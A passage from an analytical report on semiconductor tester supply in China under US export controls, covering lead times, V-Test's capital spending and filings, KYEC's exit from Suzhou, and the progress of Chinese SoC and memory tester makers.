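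Advantest's statements are more reassuring, although the company has a reason to sound reliable. In October, Advantest (2025) said investment in spare capacity had allowed it to keep to standard lead times. Three months later, Advantest (2026) said it had expanded production sooner than expected. By July it was talking to close customers about their needs over the next 18 months, whereas it had once received forecasts for only about six. It was also bringing forward its plan to build 10,000 SoC testers a year, originally due around the end of 2028, and said the next step could be 15,000 or more.

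Both accounts could be right. A company can keep its usual delivery times for most customers while buyers of one scarce configuration wait much longer. Demand also grew a lot between October and August, and the brokerage may have had other suppliers in mind. The wait of nearly a year is best treated as a report about some machines in mid-2026, not as the normal delivery time for an SoC tester.

Parts shortages give the report some support. *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* (Wang, 2026) described severe shortages in June of several kinds of chips used in testers, including processors, driver chips (which power or switch other circuits) and FPGAs (which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture). Data centres were competing for some of the same supplies. Advantest's long-term agreements with its component suppliers should protect it better than a smaller maker without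 such agreements.

A newly delivered tester can't test a new chip until engineers have developed a test program, which Data Gravity estimates takes 6 to 18 months. A test house that already owns the same model can do much of that work before the machine arrives. One that switches brands to avoid its usual supplier's long waiting list may save less time than it hoped.

### When a shortage looks like a control

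A worldwide shortage of testers could have the same visible effects as US export controls. If a Chinese test house orders an SoC tester in January and the maker promises it for December, the test house might turn away work for most of the year and buy a Chinese tester to fill the gap. Whether the delay came from a shortage or from export controls, an outside observer would see fewer imported machines, limited test capacity and a switch to domestic equipment.

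The best way to tell them apart would be to compare waiting times for the same model. If an unlisted test house in China and a similar one in Malaysia both wait 11 months, export controls probably aren't the cause. If the Malaysian company waits four months, the controls are a more likely explanation, though the maker may be serving its closest customers first. A long wait for Huawei would be weaker evidence about supply, because the seller might be waiting for a licence. Tester makers don't generally publish delivery times by customer, so outsiders can seldom make this comparison.

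Sales shares can mislead in the same way. Advantest's total sales rose from ¥367.5 billion in April–June 2026 to ¥477.7 billion in July–September. If its sales in China had stayed at about ¥70 billion, China's share would still have fallen from 19% to under 15%. Advantest expects China's share to stay around 20% or lower until new Chinese fabs open in about 2028 or 2029, and strong demand in Taiwan could be much of the reason.

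Order books are unreliable too. Gauss Chang, president of the Taiwanese test house KYEC, has warned that demand becomes distorted as it passes along the AI supply chain, so companies struggle to judge actual end-market demand (Wang, 2026, *KYEC warns AI demand is amplifying semiconductor supply-chain risks*). For example, test houses that expect long waits can order more machines than they need, which makes the waits longer. Chinese buyers have an extra reason to order early, because a new US rule could stop a delivery at any time. Export controls may therefore account for some of the queue for testers even when no licence has been refused.

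## What Chinese test houses have done

Chinese chip designers rarely name the companies that test their accelerators, and test houses seldom publish how many testers they own. However, test houses listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen must publish accounts and describe their main risks. These filings are the best public evidence of how Chinese buyers of testers have behaved under US export controls, but they cover some kinds of buyer much better than others.

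### Who tests China's AI chips

JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are the largest mainland Chinese companies that both package and test chips. *先进封装量价齐升，测试设备景气上行* (刘 and 陈, 2026), a report from the brokerage Dongguan Securities, puts their revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at 28.7, 20.1 and 12.4 billion yuan respectively. Tongfu is reportedly the main packaging and test supplier to the American chip designer AMD and handles its high-end processors and GPUs, so it has experience with very complex chips. The revenue figures are a poor guide to how many testers the three groups own, because they include packaging, which is a much bigger business than testing.

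SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) specializes in the packaging that AI accelerators need. It was the first mainland company to offer bumping for 14-nanometre chips, a step that adds the tiny metal contacts connecting a die to its package. It also does wafer sort. According to 刘 and 陈, companies of its type can do the whole process of joining several dies, while some traditional packagers only mount the joined dies on the package's base.

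SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) is on the Entity List, so it can't receive an American tester without a licence. Its revenue still reached 3.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and its half-year report for 2026 shows it has since listed its shares in Shanghai. Its growth shows that a back-end company can expand while on the Entity List, but this is only weak evidence about testers, since much of its work is bumping and packaging, and a tester built in Japan might not need a US licence.

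Independent test houses do no packaging. The two best known on the mainland are V-Test (伟测科技) and Leadyo (利扬芯片). Chip designers are their main customers, but packaging companies also send them a lot of wafer sort work. Leadyo has revenue of around 500 million yuan a year and raised 520 million yuan from convertible bonds in 2024, mainly to expand. V-Test is about three times as large and publishes more about its testers.

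Even V-Test has only a small share of the market. 刘 and 陈 estimate that chip testing in China was worth about 45 billion yuan in 2024, on the rough assumption that testing costs 7% of chip designers' sales. V-Test's revenue that year was 1.08 billion yuan, or 2.4% of that estimate.

Huawei may test some of its own chips, and press reports have linked it to packaging companies such as Quliang Electronics in Fujian province. Huawei is privately held and doesn't publish how many testers it has, so evidence is lacking where the controls are strictest. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, needs a licence for any American tester, while V-Test, the company with the most detailed public record, usually doesn't. V-Test's experience could therefore make the controls look milder than they are for Huawei.

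### V-Test's imported testers

V-Test (伟测科技) kept buying Advantest V93000 and Teradyne UltraFLEX and UltraFLEXplus machines in 2025, according to its half-year report, *2025 年半年度报告* (2025). The company claimed to have one of the largest fleets of high-end test equipment in mainland China but didn't give a number. Most of its machines are imported, mainly from Japan, Taiwan, the United States and South Korea.

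V-Test said in the same report that, as of August 2025, export controls had not restricted any of its imported equipment or the imported equipment it needed for the projects it was raising money for. It warned that this could change if the US widened its controls on chip equipment.

That statement fits the legal position of an unlisted test house. V-Test names SMIC, which is on the Entity List, among its customers, so working for a listed company apparently hadn't ended its access to American and Japanese testers. V-Test didn't specify what it does for SMIC, and the work may have nothing to do with AI chips.

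Spending by V-Test (伟测科技) has grown quickly. The figures below come from the company's plan for a new convertible bond, *向不特定对象发行可转换公司债券预案* (2026), except for the last row, which is calculated from the other rows.

| Billion yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on equipment, buildings and other long-term assets | 1.22 | 1.48 | 2.95 |
| Revenue | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| Fixed assets at year end | 1.96 | 2.89 | 4.13 |
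| Construction in progress at year end | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Revenue per yuan of fixed assets | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

V-Test spent another 0.99 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026. The plan doesn't separate testers from buildings, probers and handlers, so any count of testers is a guess. An average SoC tester costs about $1.8 million, or roughly 12.6 million yuan. If half of the 2025 spending went on such machines, V-Test bought about 117 that year. The earlier example needed 83 testers for a million accelerators, so V-Test, a medium-sized Chinese company, may have bought more than that.

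Most of those machines don't test AI chips. The brokerage analysts 翟 and 吴 (2026) report in *异构聚力，智算未来* that computing chips made up 20% of V-Test's business in 2025, up 13.6 percentage points from 2024. This group probably includes ordinary processors as well as AI accelerators. If these are shares of revenue, V-Test's computing business grew from about 69 million to 315 million yuan and accounted for about half of the company's growth.

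The typical chip V-Test tests is still simple. Another broker's note, *营收和利润强劲增长，继续加码各基地高端产能建设* (2026), reports that the company earned 633 million yuan from final test of 3.97 billion chips in 2025, or about 0.16 yuan each. Twenty minutes on an SoC tester costs about 120 yuan in depreciation alone, so accelerators can be only a tiny fraction of the chips V-Test tests. But its final-test revenue per chip rose by about 30% in a year, which could be due to higher prices or to more complex chips that take longer to test.

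### Was V-Test stockpiling?

V-Test's spending doubled in 2025. The company said in August 2025 that it was using more than 90% of its capacity, which suggests it was not stockpiling ahead of new controls. If it had been buying far ahead of demand, it should have had idle machines.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Revenue per yuan of fixed assets barely changed while those assets more than doubled, so V-Test seems to have found work for its new equipment about as fast as it installed it. V-Test also borrowed much of the money for that equipment, so leaving testers unused would be expensive. Its long-term bank loans rose from 0.48 billion yuan at the end of 2023 to 2.70 billion in March 2026.

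There are some hints of early buying. Construction in progress, which can include machines not yet in service, more than doubled in 2025. Prepayments to suppliers rose from 3 million to 123 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, although the plan gives no breakdown. V-Test also cited equipment stocking as one reason its inventory was turning over more slowly. But that inventory was worth only 35 million yuan, less than the price of three SoC testers, and probably consisted mostly of consumables and spare parts.

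V-Test attributes its spending to demand from AI and driver-assistance chips and to Chinese customers replacing foreign suppliers. Long delivery times are another reason to order early, and 陆 cites a September report by Soochow Securities that they were getting longer at the leading foreign makers. V-Test may well have brought some orders forward because of the controls, but its accounts are mostly what one would expect of a fast-growing company with full factories.

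The controls may also have raised V-Test's spending indirectly. The company reports that designers of high-end chips are moving their testing from foreign suppliers to domestic ones, partly to reduce risk. If a Chinese designer moves its testing from Taiwan to Shanghai because it fears new US rules, V-Test needs more testers even if the designer's chip output stays the same. V-Test doesn't say how much of its growth comes from such moves.

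### Reading what companies tell investors

A company raising money has to disclose risks, and a warning can protect it if things go wrong later. It also wants investors to believe that it can buy the equipment it is asking them to fund. V-Test's statement serves both purposes, with an assurance about the present and a warning about the future. The assurance is more useful because it is a factual claim that Teradyne or a regulator could contradict, while almost any Chinese company that depends on imported machines could make the warning.

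V-Test made its statement a month before BIS issued the 50% rule and well before Congress took up the MATCH Act, so the statement may be out of date. On 25 August 2026, the Shanghai exchange agreed to review V-Test's application for a new bond that would raise up to 2 billion yuan, according to 伟测科技's *关于向不特定对象发行可转换公司债券申请获得上海证券交易所受理的公告* (2026). The prospectus filed with that application is the best place to check whether V-Test still describes its equipment as unrestricted or has dropped the sentence.

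Large sums in such filings can overstate spending on testers. V-Test (伟测科技) told the exchange that its board approved a request in April 2026 for bank credit lines of up to 10 billion yuan, more than six times its 2025 revenue. That is a ceiling for all kinds of borrowing, including working capital and trade finance. V-Test would use 500 million of the 2 billion yuan from the bond to repay loans and provide working capital. The rest would go to new sites in Shanghai and Chengdu, which need buildings as well as testers.

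The speed at which a company spends bond money can also mislead readers about when it bought equipment. Chinese companies commonly start a project with their own money and reimburse themselves when the bond money arrives, as V-Test says it will do with its new bond. By June 2025, only months after issuing an earlier bond, V-Test had used 89% of the money set aside for its Wuxi project and 97% of the money for Nanjing. This could reflect a rush to buy before new rules, but the machines may have arrived long before the bond money.

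Better evidence of harm from export controls would be specific, such as a named model that a supplier could no longer deliver, a project delayed for lack of a tester, or a write-down on machines that had lost support. V-Test's half-year report recorded no event that had seriously damaged its competitive position.

### Used, rented and customer-owned testers

Chinese test houses could plausibly buy used testers to avoid a long wait or a reluctant supplier. Used testers keep their value well because owners can often upgrade them with new cards. An American tester remains subject to the EAR after resale, but second-hand sellers may check their buyers less carefully than Teradyne does.

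V-Test may have sold into this market itself. Its accounts show that it received 115 million yuan from selling long-term assets in 2025, up from 5 million the year before, and booked a gain of 34 million. The assets therefore sold for roughly 40% more than their book value. If they were testers, the gain would suggest strong demand for used machines in China. But V-Test's bond plan doesn't identify the assets or the buyers, and the gain could have come from something else, such as property.

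V-Test rents test equipment to customers as a sideline, so a chip designer can use a tester without ordering one from Advantest or Teradyne. In its half-year report, V-Test doesn't name the customers or give the number of machines. It presents the service as a way to build customer loyalty and doesn't connect it to export controls. Renting an American tester to Huawei would probably need a US licence, because it would give a company on the US Entity List the use of the machine.

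Some chip designers place their own testers at a test house, which makes its accounts a poor guide to its capacity. V-Test's fixed assets, for example, would normally exclude machines its customers own. V-Test charges by tester configuration and hours used, so customer-owned machines might show up as unusually low revenue per hour of testing, but outsiders don't have the data to check this.

### Needing fewer imported testers

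Test houses could also buy testers from both foreign and Chinese makers, so that losing one supplier wouldn't stop production. V-Test buys some Chinese equipment, but its half-year report doesn't specify whether this includes SoC testers. Soochow Securities puts China's localisation rate at only about 5% for SoC testers and 8–10% for memory testers, according to 陆.

V-Test listed 18 research projects in mid-2025, with a combined budget of 197 million yuan. Three involve the V93000 and three involve testers from Taiwan's Chroma, including one that uses both. Another involves Teradyne's older J750. None of the project descriptions names a tester from a mainland Chinese maker. If V-Test had been preparing to move complex chips to Chinese testers, its engineers would have had to develop test programs for them, and the list would be a natural place to mention that work. But smaller trials could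 have gone unlisted, and the list is now more than a year old.

One of the Chroma projects aims to lower the tester requirements for automotive chips. V-Test describes this as a way to balance cost against how many faults the tests can catch. Test engineers would do such work even without export controls, so cheaper test methods alone don't show that a company is short of advanced machines.

The same caution applies to system-level test. A test house short of SoC testers could shift some of the testers' work to system-level test. V-Test offers system-level test and burn-in, but as extra services on top of wafer sort and final test. Chipmakers elsewhere are also adding system-level test for their AI chips, even though they can buy as many SoC testers as the makers can deliver.

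With built-in self-test, the designer adds circuits to the chip that generate test patterns and check the results, so the tester needs less pattern memory and fewer fast channels. The tester still has to power the chip, which is one of the hardest parts of testing an accelerator. A test house can't add these circuits to a finished design, so any shift toward self-test because of export controls would appear in chips from designers such as Huawei or Cambricon. Self-test is already standard in large chips everywhere, so no one could attribute an increase to the controls unless the designer explained the reason for it.

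A Chinese group could also test chips abroad. Tongfu has a plant in Penang, Malaysia, Huatian owns the Malaysian packaging company Unisem, and JCET has plants in Singapore and South Korea. But all three groups acquired these businesses between 2015 and 2019, so the acquisitions can't have been a response to the controls of October 2022.

Forehope, a smaller packaging company, is a newer example. It announced a Malaysian plant in January 2026 and plans to invest up to 2.1 billion yuan in it. 刘 and 陈 describe its products as packages for connected devices and power modules, which are far simpler than AI accelerators. Moving abroad would also do little for Huawei, because the Entity List applies to a listed company's purchases in Malaysia as well as in China.

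### King Yuan leaves Suzhou

King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a large Taiwanese test house, announced in April 2024 that it would sell its 92.16% stake in King Long Technology, its test business in Suzhou. A group of mostly Chinese buyers agreed to pay 4.885 billion yuan, or about $675 million. Tongfu, one of the buyers, took 26% of the company. The sale is the best-known case of a foreign test house leaving China since the US controls began.

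Fortune (2024) reported that KYEC, in its stock exchange filing, mentioned "many uncertainties" in King Long's operating environment. In a separate statement, the company pointed to geopolitics and US restrictions on China's chip industry. A Taipei Times editorial (2024) said KYEC had also cited overcapacity in China, which is an ordinary commercial reason to leave.

These explanations include US policy, but not a refusal by Advantest or Teradyne to supply the Suzhou plant. General restrictions on Chinese chipmaking could have hurt King Long in other ways, for instance if foreign customers moved their orders elsewhere or Chinese customers preferred a Chinese-owned supplier. KYEC did mention high-end test equipment, but as something it would buy with the proceeds.

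KYEC had a good use for the sale proceeds in Taiwan. Taipei Times described it as a major tester of Nvidia's AI chips and reported that it was raising its 2024 capital budget by about 75%, to NT$12.28 billion, to meet demand for AI and high-performance chips. The sale would bring NT$16.6 billion to Taiwan, more than the enlarged budget, and KYEC expected a gain of NT$3.83 billion on it. KYEC might therefore have sold a plant in a crowded market even if it could have bought any tester it wanted there.

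When KYEC sold its shares in King Long, King Long kept its plant and machines in China, so Chinese investors gained control of test capacity that a Taiwanese company had built. King Long may find it harder to expand under Chinese ownership if US rules tighten, and some foreign customers may have taken their chips elsewhere. Neither would necessarily reduce the capacity available to Chinese chip designers, and losing foreign customers could increase it.

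KYEC has since expanded outside China, opening a plant in Singapore on 22 May 2026 that offers wafer sort, final test, burn-in and system-level test, partly for high-performance chips, according to KYEC (2026). V-Test meanwhile borrowed heavily to build more test capacity on the mainland. In August 2025 it reported no restrictions on its imported testers. It also said that designers of high-end chips were moving their testing to Chinese suppliers.

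## How close Chinese-made testers are to the imported ones

Chinese makers already supply most of the analog testers that Chinese companies buy, and some now have large orders for memory test equipment. They are much further behind in SoC testers, which AI accelerators need. By late 2026 their newest SoC testers were mostly in trials or small batches, and there was no public evidence that a chipmaker was testing large AI accelerators on them in volume.

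Four Chinese tester makers matter most in this comparison. Changchuan (长川科技) is the largest and also sells handlers and probers. Huafeng (华峰测控) built its business on testers for analog and power chips. Jingzhida (精智达) started in display inspection and moved into memory testing. Yuexin (悦芯科技), which isn't listed on a stock exchange, makes memory testers.

### How to judge a replacement

A tester's specification sheet lists its data rate, channel count, pattern memory, maximum current and number of parallel sites. Buying more machines can make up for too few channels or too little memory, but not for too little current or a data rate below that of the chip's interface.

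Even these figures can mislead. If a tester that needs 100 seconds for one chip can test four together in the same time, it tests four times as many chips per hour. If the four chips have to share some of its electronics and take 160 seconds, it tests only 2.5 times as many, but the sheet lists four sites in both cases. Similarly, a maximum current doesn't show how far the voltage dips when the chip's load suddenly jumps.

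A specification sheet can't show measured uptime, the cost of converting test programs, or whether a volume customer has accepted the machine. Uptime takes months of factory use to establish. To convert a program, engineers translate the patterns, timing and limits, build new boards, and run the same chips through the old and new testers. If the two testers give different results for a chip, the engineers must find out which one is wrong. According to a broker's note that 中财网 summarised in August 2026, test programs are closely tied to the chip's design, and a qualified platform is very expensive to replace.

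Small differences between two testers' results can cost a chipmaker more than the testers themselves. If a new machine wrongly rejects 1% of good packages, a run of a million accelerators worth $20,000 each would have 10,000 wrongly rejected packages, worth $200 million. The imported testers in the earlier example, which assumed the same number of accelerators, would cost about $150 million. Retesting would recover some of the rejected packages, but a chipmaker still has little reason to take this risk for a cheaper tester if it can buy the one it already knows.

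Acceptance by a volume customer is the best evidence of how close a tester is to the imported ones, since the customer has to check most of the other points first. In reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange, Jingzhida (2026) said it validates its equipment in two stages. It first runs a prototype under extreme conditions in its own factory, then puts a machine on a customer's production line and adapts it to the customer's process. Jingzhida counts development as successful after the factory stage, so a maker can truthfully announce that it has developed a tester before any customer has used it.

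### The machines so far

In this table, "announced" means the maker has shown or described the machine, "delivered" means at least one customer has received it, and "volume use" means customers run it in regular production.

| Chinese tester | Leading imported platform | Comparison | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changchuan D9000, for SoC and logic chips | V93000 EXA Scale | No public side-by-side test | Delivered; use on large AI accelerators unconfirmed |
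| Huafeng STS8600, for SoCs | V93000 EXA Scale | No public side-by-side test | Delivered in small batches |
| Jingzhida SoC tester | V93000 EXA Scale | No public side-by-side test | Announced |
| Jingzhida 9 Gbps memory tester | Advantest T5801 | Half the T5801's data rate with two-level signals | Delivered |
| Jingzhida 18 Gbps memory tester | Advantest T5801 | Same target rate with two-level signals | Announced |
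| Jingzhida memory burn-in and repair equipment | Imported burn-in systems | No public side-by-side test | Volume use |
| Yuexin TM8000, for memory | Advantest's memory testers | No public side-by-side test | Reportedly passed volume validation |
| SoC tester linked to Huawei | V93000 EXA Scale | None possible | None publicly announced |

The D9000 has the strongest commercial position of the SoC testers, because Changchuan already sells to the big Chinese test groups. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, Changchuan lists JCET, Huatian, Tongfu and Taiwan's ASE among its customers, but it doesn't say which of them own a D9000. Some may buy only handlers. Changchuan says it has partly replaced imported testers and handlers, and it lists digital testers among its development priorities. 陆 reports that it has also introduced a handler for testing AI chips and GPUs at three temperatures.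 A test house could use that handler with an imported tester, so handler sales wouldn't show that customers trust the D9000.

Huafeng's STS8600 shows how slowly customers accept a new platform. Huafeng launched it in 2023, and customers were still validating it at the end of 2025. By then Huafeng had spent about 317 million yuan on its large SoC test system. The STS8600 reached small-batch installation in 2026. It took this long despite Huafeng's general experience with testers. The company had installed more than 8,000 worldwide by then, but most of its business is in analog and power chips, where data rates and channel counts are much lower.

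Jingzhida made its SoC tester a main exhibit at the Shenzhen chip fair in October 2026 and is aiming it at makers of GPUs and CPUs. Its filing four months earlier listed the machine as a research project, along with a tester for HBM and a custom chip for its testers. Jingzhida asked the exchange for permission to withhold each project's progress and unsolved problems, but said work on the projects had reached stages such as verified designs, samples and finished modules. This suggests it had working prototypes at best.

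Jingzhida's memory products are much further along. Leading Chinese customers use its burn-in and repair equipment in volume, and the company names the memory maker CXMT as a stable buyer. Jingzhida delivered its first 9 Gbps final-test machine in 2025. According to 陆, that speed roughly covers today's mainstream DDR5 and LPDDR5X memory, but the next mobile generation, LPDDR6, starts above 10 Gbps per pin. Jingzhida's 18 Gbps model met its main technical targets in the first half of 2026. Advantest's T5801, announced in 2025, also runs at 18 Gbps with ordinary two-level signals, but reaches 36 Gbps with a three-level signal that carries more data per pulse.

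Yuexin's TM8000 has the most impressive claim to customer acceptance among the memory testers. 中财网's *AI引爆存储测试需求 国产ATE迎来规模放量拐点* (2026) reports that the TM8000 series passed volume-production validation at a leading customer. The article doesn't name the customer or give the number of machines, and Yuexin publishes no accounts that outsiders can check.

Neither Huawei nor any company tied to it appears to sell an SoC tester publicly. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker often linked to Huawei, is better known for front-end and inspection tools. The note that 中财网 summarised in August forecasts that Huawei's Ascend chips will increase demand for Chinese testers, but it names no Chinese machine that already tests those chips. Huawei could have an in-house tester, or use imported machines it bought before the restrictions.

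StatementDog's *泰瑞達 (TER) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) includes a summary of Teradyne's July earnings call that lists local Chinese competition as a risk, especially in the automotive and industrial markets. Those markets buy many analog and power chips, so one would expect Chinese tester makers to take business there first.

### Where the localisation rates come from

Chinese makers supplied more than 85% of the analog and mixed-signal testers bought in China, 8–10% of the memory testers and about 5% of the SoC testers, according to figures 陆 gave in October 2026. The article gives no separate source for these figures, which come straight after market shares credited to Soochow Securities.

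In September, 中财网 cited an unnamed research report for the same 8–10% memory figure and for a forecast that China's memory tester market would grow from 4.8 billion yuan in 2026 to 15.5 billion in 2027. 陆 credits that forecast to a September report by Soochow, so the two articles almost certainly draw on one brokerage and shouldn't count as independent estimates. Neither article specifies whether the rates are based on sales value or number of machines, or which year they describe. The September report also recommended shares in Changchuan and another Chinese equipment maker.

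The 8–10% Chinese share of the memory tester market looks low beside Jingzhida's sales. In a 4.8 billion yuan market, that share would give all Chinese makers together 384–480 million yuan of sales in 2026, but Jingzhida alone took in 625 million yuan from memory test products in 2025. The figures may not conflict, because Jingzhida's revenue includes burn-in equipment and probe cards, which Soochow may not count as testers. But the Chinese share of all memory test equipment is probably higher than 8–10%.

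Advantest's sales provide a check on the SoC rate. On the figures given earlier, Advantest sold roughly 2.6 billion yuan of SoC testers in China in April–June 2026. If that was two-thirds of imports, total imports were about 3.9 billion yuan, and a 5% localisation rate would put Chinese makers' sales at about 0.2 billion. Even if Changchuan made all of those sales, they would be only about a fifth of its tester revenue, which averaged 0.94 billion yuan a quarter in the first half of the year. Soochow may, however, exclude simpler digital testers that Changchuan would call SoC testers.

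Other sources agree that foreign makers still hold most of the overall market. According to Jingzhida's filing, the two largest foreign companies held 80% of the mainland tester market in 2024. 孙 and 王 (2024), analysts at a Chinese brokerage, put Huafeng's share of that market at 8% and Changchuan's at 5% in 2021. These figures are compatible with a domestic share of more than 85% for analog testers, because those machines are cheaper and make up a small part of the market by value.

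At these rates, analog testers might pass the 75% supply threshold in the Senate version of the MATCH Act, but SoC testers would fall far short.

### Orders, revenue and new capital

陆 reports that Jingzhida announced contracts for memory test equipment and fixtures worth 1.311 billion yuan in January 2026 and about 1.576 billion in September. They total about 2.89 billion yuan including tax. At the standard 13% value-added tax, that is about 2.56 billion before tax, or four times Jingzhida's 2025 revenue from memory testing. The totals don't show how much is for complete testers and how much is for burn-in equipment or probe cards, and they give no information about its SoC tester.

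| Maker | 2025 revenue (yuan) | Fundraising | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changchuan | 5.29 billion, including 3.20 billion from testers | 3.13 billion from new shares; Hong Kong listing planned | About 2.19 billion for developing high-end testers and other equipment |
| Huafeng | 1.35 billion | 749 million from convertible bonds | Test system using its own chips |
| Jingzhida | 1.13 billion, including 625 million from memory testing | Up to 2.86 billion sought from new shares | Memory tester plant; SoC and HBM tester research; working capital |
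| Yuexin | Not published | More than 1.2 billion from investors including China's national chip fund | Research and production capacity |

陆 dates Changchuan's share issue to March, which is probably too early. According to Changchuan's report on the issue (2026), from July, the board was still extending the shareholders' approval for it on 24 April. In May, Jingzhida reduced its own request, which had been 2.96 billion yuan.

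Huafeng originally planned to raise 1 billion yuan through a bond, partly to build a factory for high-end SoC testers. In June 2025 it removed the factory from the bond and said it would pay for the factory from its own or other funds (Huafeng, 2025). The bond now finances a custom chip and a tester built around it, so it will add little to STS8600 output in the near term.

These sums are large for the companies but small compared with their rivals' resources. Advantest's sales in April–June 2026 were about 15.2 billion yuan, nearly three times Changchuan's revenue for all of 2025.

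The Chinese maker Jingzhida's revenue rose 74% between 2023 and 2025, but its net profit fell from 112 million to 70 million yuan. The company attributes the fall to higher research spending and larger provisions for customers who might not pay. Its gross margin on memory test products was 28% in 2025, compared with 55% for Changchuan as a whole and 74% for Huafeng. Low prices may be helping Jingzhida win orders, but it withheld the prices of individual products from its filing, so outsiders can't tell how much of the margin gap comes from discounts.

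Jingzhida started building its first self-owned factory in Shenzhen on 10 October. Under the plan, the project will take seven years to reach full output. The plant will make memory test equipment, so even if it succeeds, it won't directly relieve a shortage of SoC testers.

### What holds the makers back

The custom chips in the pin electronics are the hardest parts to copy. At 9 Gbps each bit lasts about 111 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and at 18 Gbps about 56. The tester must time every signal to within a small fraction of that, on hundreds or thousands of channels at once. A general-purpose chip can do part of this, but combining timing, drivers and comparators in one custom chip saves space and power and makes the channels more alike.

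Developing such a chip has high upfront costs. Jingzhida's research centre in Shanghai has a planned budget of 1.59 billion yuan, more than eight times the company's total research spending in 2025. This includes 160 million yuan for a foundry to make trial versions of its custom chips. The centre will also work on SoC and HBM testers, display inspection and the use of AI in testing. Huafeng (2026) warned bond buyers that its own chip has to combine circuit design, signal processing and algorithms, and that slight errors could affect performance and stability.

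The US licence requirement for parts going to Chinese tester makers adds to the difficulty. A maker with its own custom chips needs fewer listed American parts, which is one reason for Huafeng's project. Jingzhida says that it has lined up domestic suppliers for its core materials and that its supply chain is basically secure, but it didn't say whether the domestic parts perform as well.

Connectors and cabling are a less obvious obstacle. A signal on a circuit board travels about 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a 1.5-centimetre difference in path length shifts its arrival by about 100 picoseconds, nearly a whole bit at 9 Gbps. The tester maker has to match and calibrate the paths, and the connectors must keep their electrical properties through repeated use. Jingzhida lists high-speed connections for very large numbers of channels among its core technologies and says they are in volume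 production. That experience comes mainly from memory testing and doesn't include the very large currents of an AI accelerator. Soochow Securities (东吴证券, 2025) says the higher pin counts and currents of Chinese accelerators make testing significantly harder.

Existing software and staff habits may keep customers from switching to Chinese testers for longer than the hardware does. V-Test's engineers, for example, have spent years writing programs for SmarTest and IG-XL and are used to working with them. A Chinese maker can write software that converts old programs automatically, but customers still have to check the converted programs and learn to find faults on the new machine.

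The foreign makers also start working with customers earlier. Advantest worked with Nvidia from the research and validation stage of its GPUs, according to the note 中财网 summarised in August. Xie Siyao, a Jingzhida director, told 陆 that customers now need test equipment while they are still developing a chip, and adjust their manufacturing in response to the results. A maker that arrives after production has started has to persuade the customer to repeat that work.

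New chip designs are the best opportunity for Chinese tester makers, because the customer has to write a new test program anyway. 周 and 李 (2025) of Soochow Securities describe a Huawei plan for four new Ascend chips between early 2026 and the end of 2028. Huawei has a strong reason to bring a Chinese tester maker into those projects early. But if it kept its current testers, it could probably reuse some of its existing programs and boards, so switching would take extra work even for a new design.

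### Why a trial order is hard to explain

Export controls, shortages and subsidies can each lead a Chinese buyer to try a domestic tester. A company on the Entity List may be unable to buy an American machine legally, and an unlisted company may fear losing access to spare parts and software later. During a shortage, a Chinese machine available in three months can be more useful than a better one that arrives in eleven. Subsidies lower the cost of developing the machine or the price the buyer pays. China's national chip fund invested in Yuexin's funding round, and another broker's note summarised by 中财网 lists policy support, value for money and quick service among the Chinese makers' advantages.

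朱 (2026), an analyst at Capital Securities, attributed Changchuan's growth to AI demand and to foreign suppliers cutting off high-end equipment. The cutoff is a plausible explanation for sales to customers on the Entity List, but a less convincing one for sales to ordinary test houses, since V-Test reported in August 2025 that it could still get the imported equipment it needed.

Changchuan's sales don't clearly show an effect from the controls either. Its revenue fell 31% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 rules, and doubled in 2024. In its application to sell shares, the company attributed such swings to the economy, the chip industry's cycle and customer demand, according to a letter from its auditors (2026).

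Changchuan's recent growth is also close to the market's. Its tester revenue rose by 55% in 2025, while Advantest estimates that the world market for SoC testers grew by about 68%. In the first half of 2026, Changchuan's tester revenue rose by 50%. In April–June, Advantest's total sales grew by 39% and Teradyne's semiconductor test revenue by 128%. Changchuan may still have gained share in China, since much of the foreign makers' growth came from elsewhere. But its growth alone doesn't show that customers are replacing imported testers, because the whole market grew quickly.

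The causes also affect one another. US limits on AI chips and Beijing's reported instruction to large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's increase demand for Chinese accelerators. Making more accelerators requires more testers, which lengthens the wait for imported ones and gives the Chinese government more reason to subsidise local makers. A test house might order a D9000 because it faces an eleven-month wait for an imported tester, expects tighter US rules and can get a local grant. If it would have bought a V93000 had any one of these been missing, then each of them caused the order, and adding up their separate effects would count the same sale three times.

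Repeat orders after waiting times shorten would help to separate these causes. If unlisted test houses then went back to the V93000, they probably tried Chinese machines mainly because of the shortage. If they kept buying Chinese machines without a subsidy, they might still fear new controls, or they might have found the machines good enough.

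## Judging whether the controls slow AI chip production

Export controls on testers reduce China's AI chip output only if chips that could otherwise ship are waiting to be tested. If a licence is refused, Teradyne can lose a sale without any change in the number of AI chips that reach customers.

Suppose Chinese plants can make enough processor dies for 150,000 accelerators a month, but have enough HBM for only 70,000 and enough tester time for 80,000. They ship 70,000. If a refused licence cuts test capacity to 75,000, output stays the same, but if it cuts capacity to 60,000, output falls by 10,000 a month. Even the smaller cut could reduce output later, when the plants have more HBM.

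### Signs that testers are the limit

The clearest sign that the controls are slowing production would be a growing stock of untested packages. In the example, the stock would grow by 10,000 packages a month. A large but steady stock is less serious, because it delays every chip without reducing the number that ship each month. Other signs would be higher prices for tester time, longer queues at test houses, and a fall in output after a denied sale even though dies and HBM kept arriving.

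Most of these signs have other possible causes. For example, V-Test's higher revenue per chip and nearly full factories in 2025 could reflect a shortage of tester time, but also a shift to more complex chips.

A test queue could also explain part of the long production time for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend processors, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips. At 125,000 accelerators a month, five extra months would mean parts for an additional 625,000 accelerators in the production line. Some could be waiting for wafer sort, but SMIC's more complicated manufacturing process is a likelier reason for most of the delay, and the estimate doesn't break down the time by step.

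### What the tester makers sell in China

Teradyne's revenue from China rose in both 2024 and 2025, according to Teradyne's accounts.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
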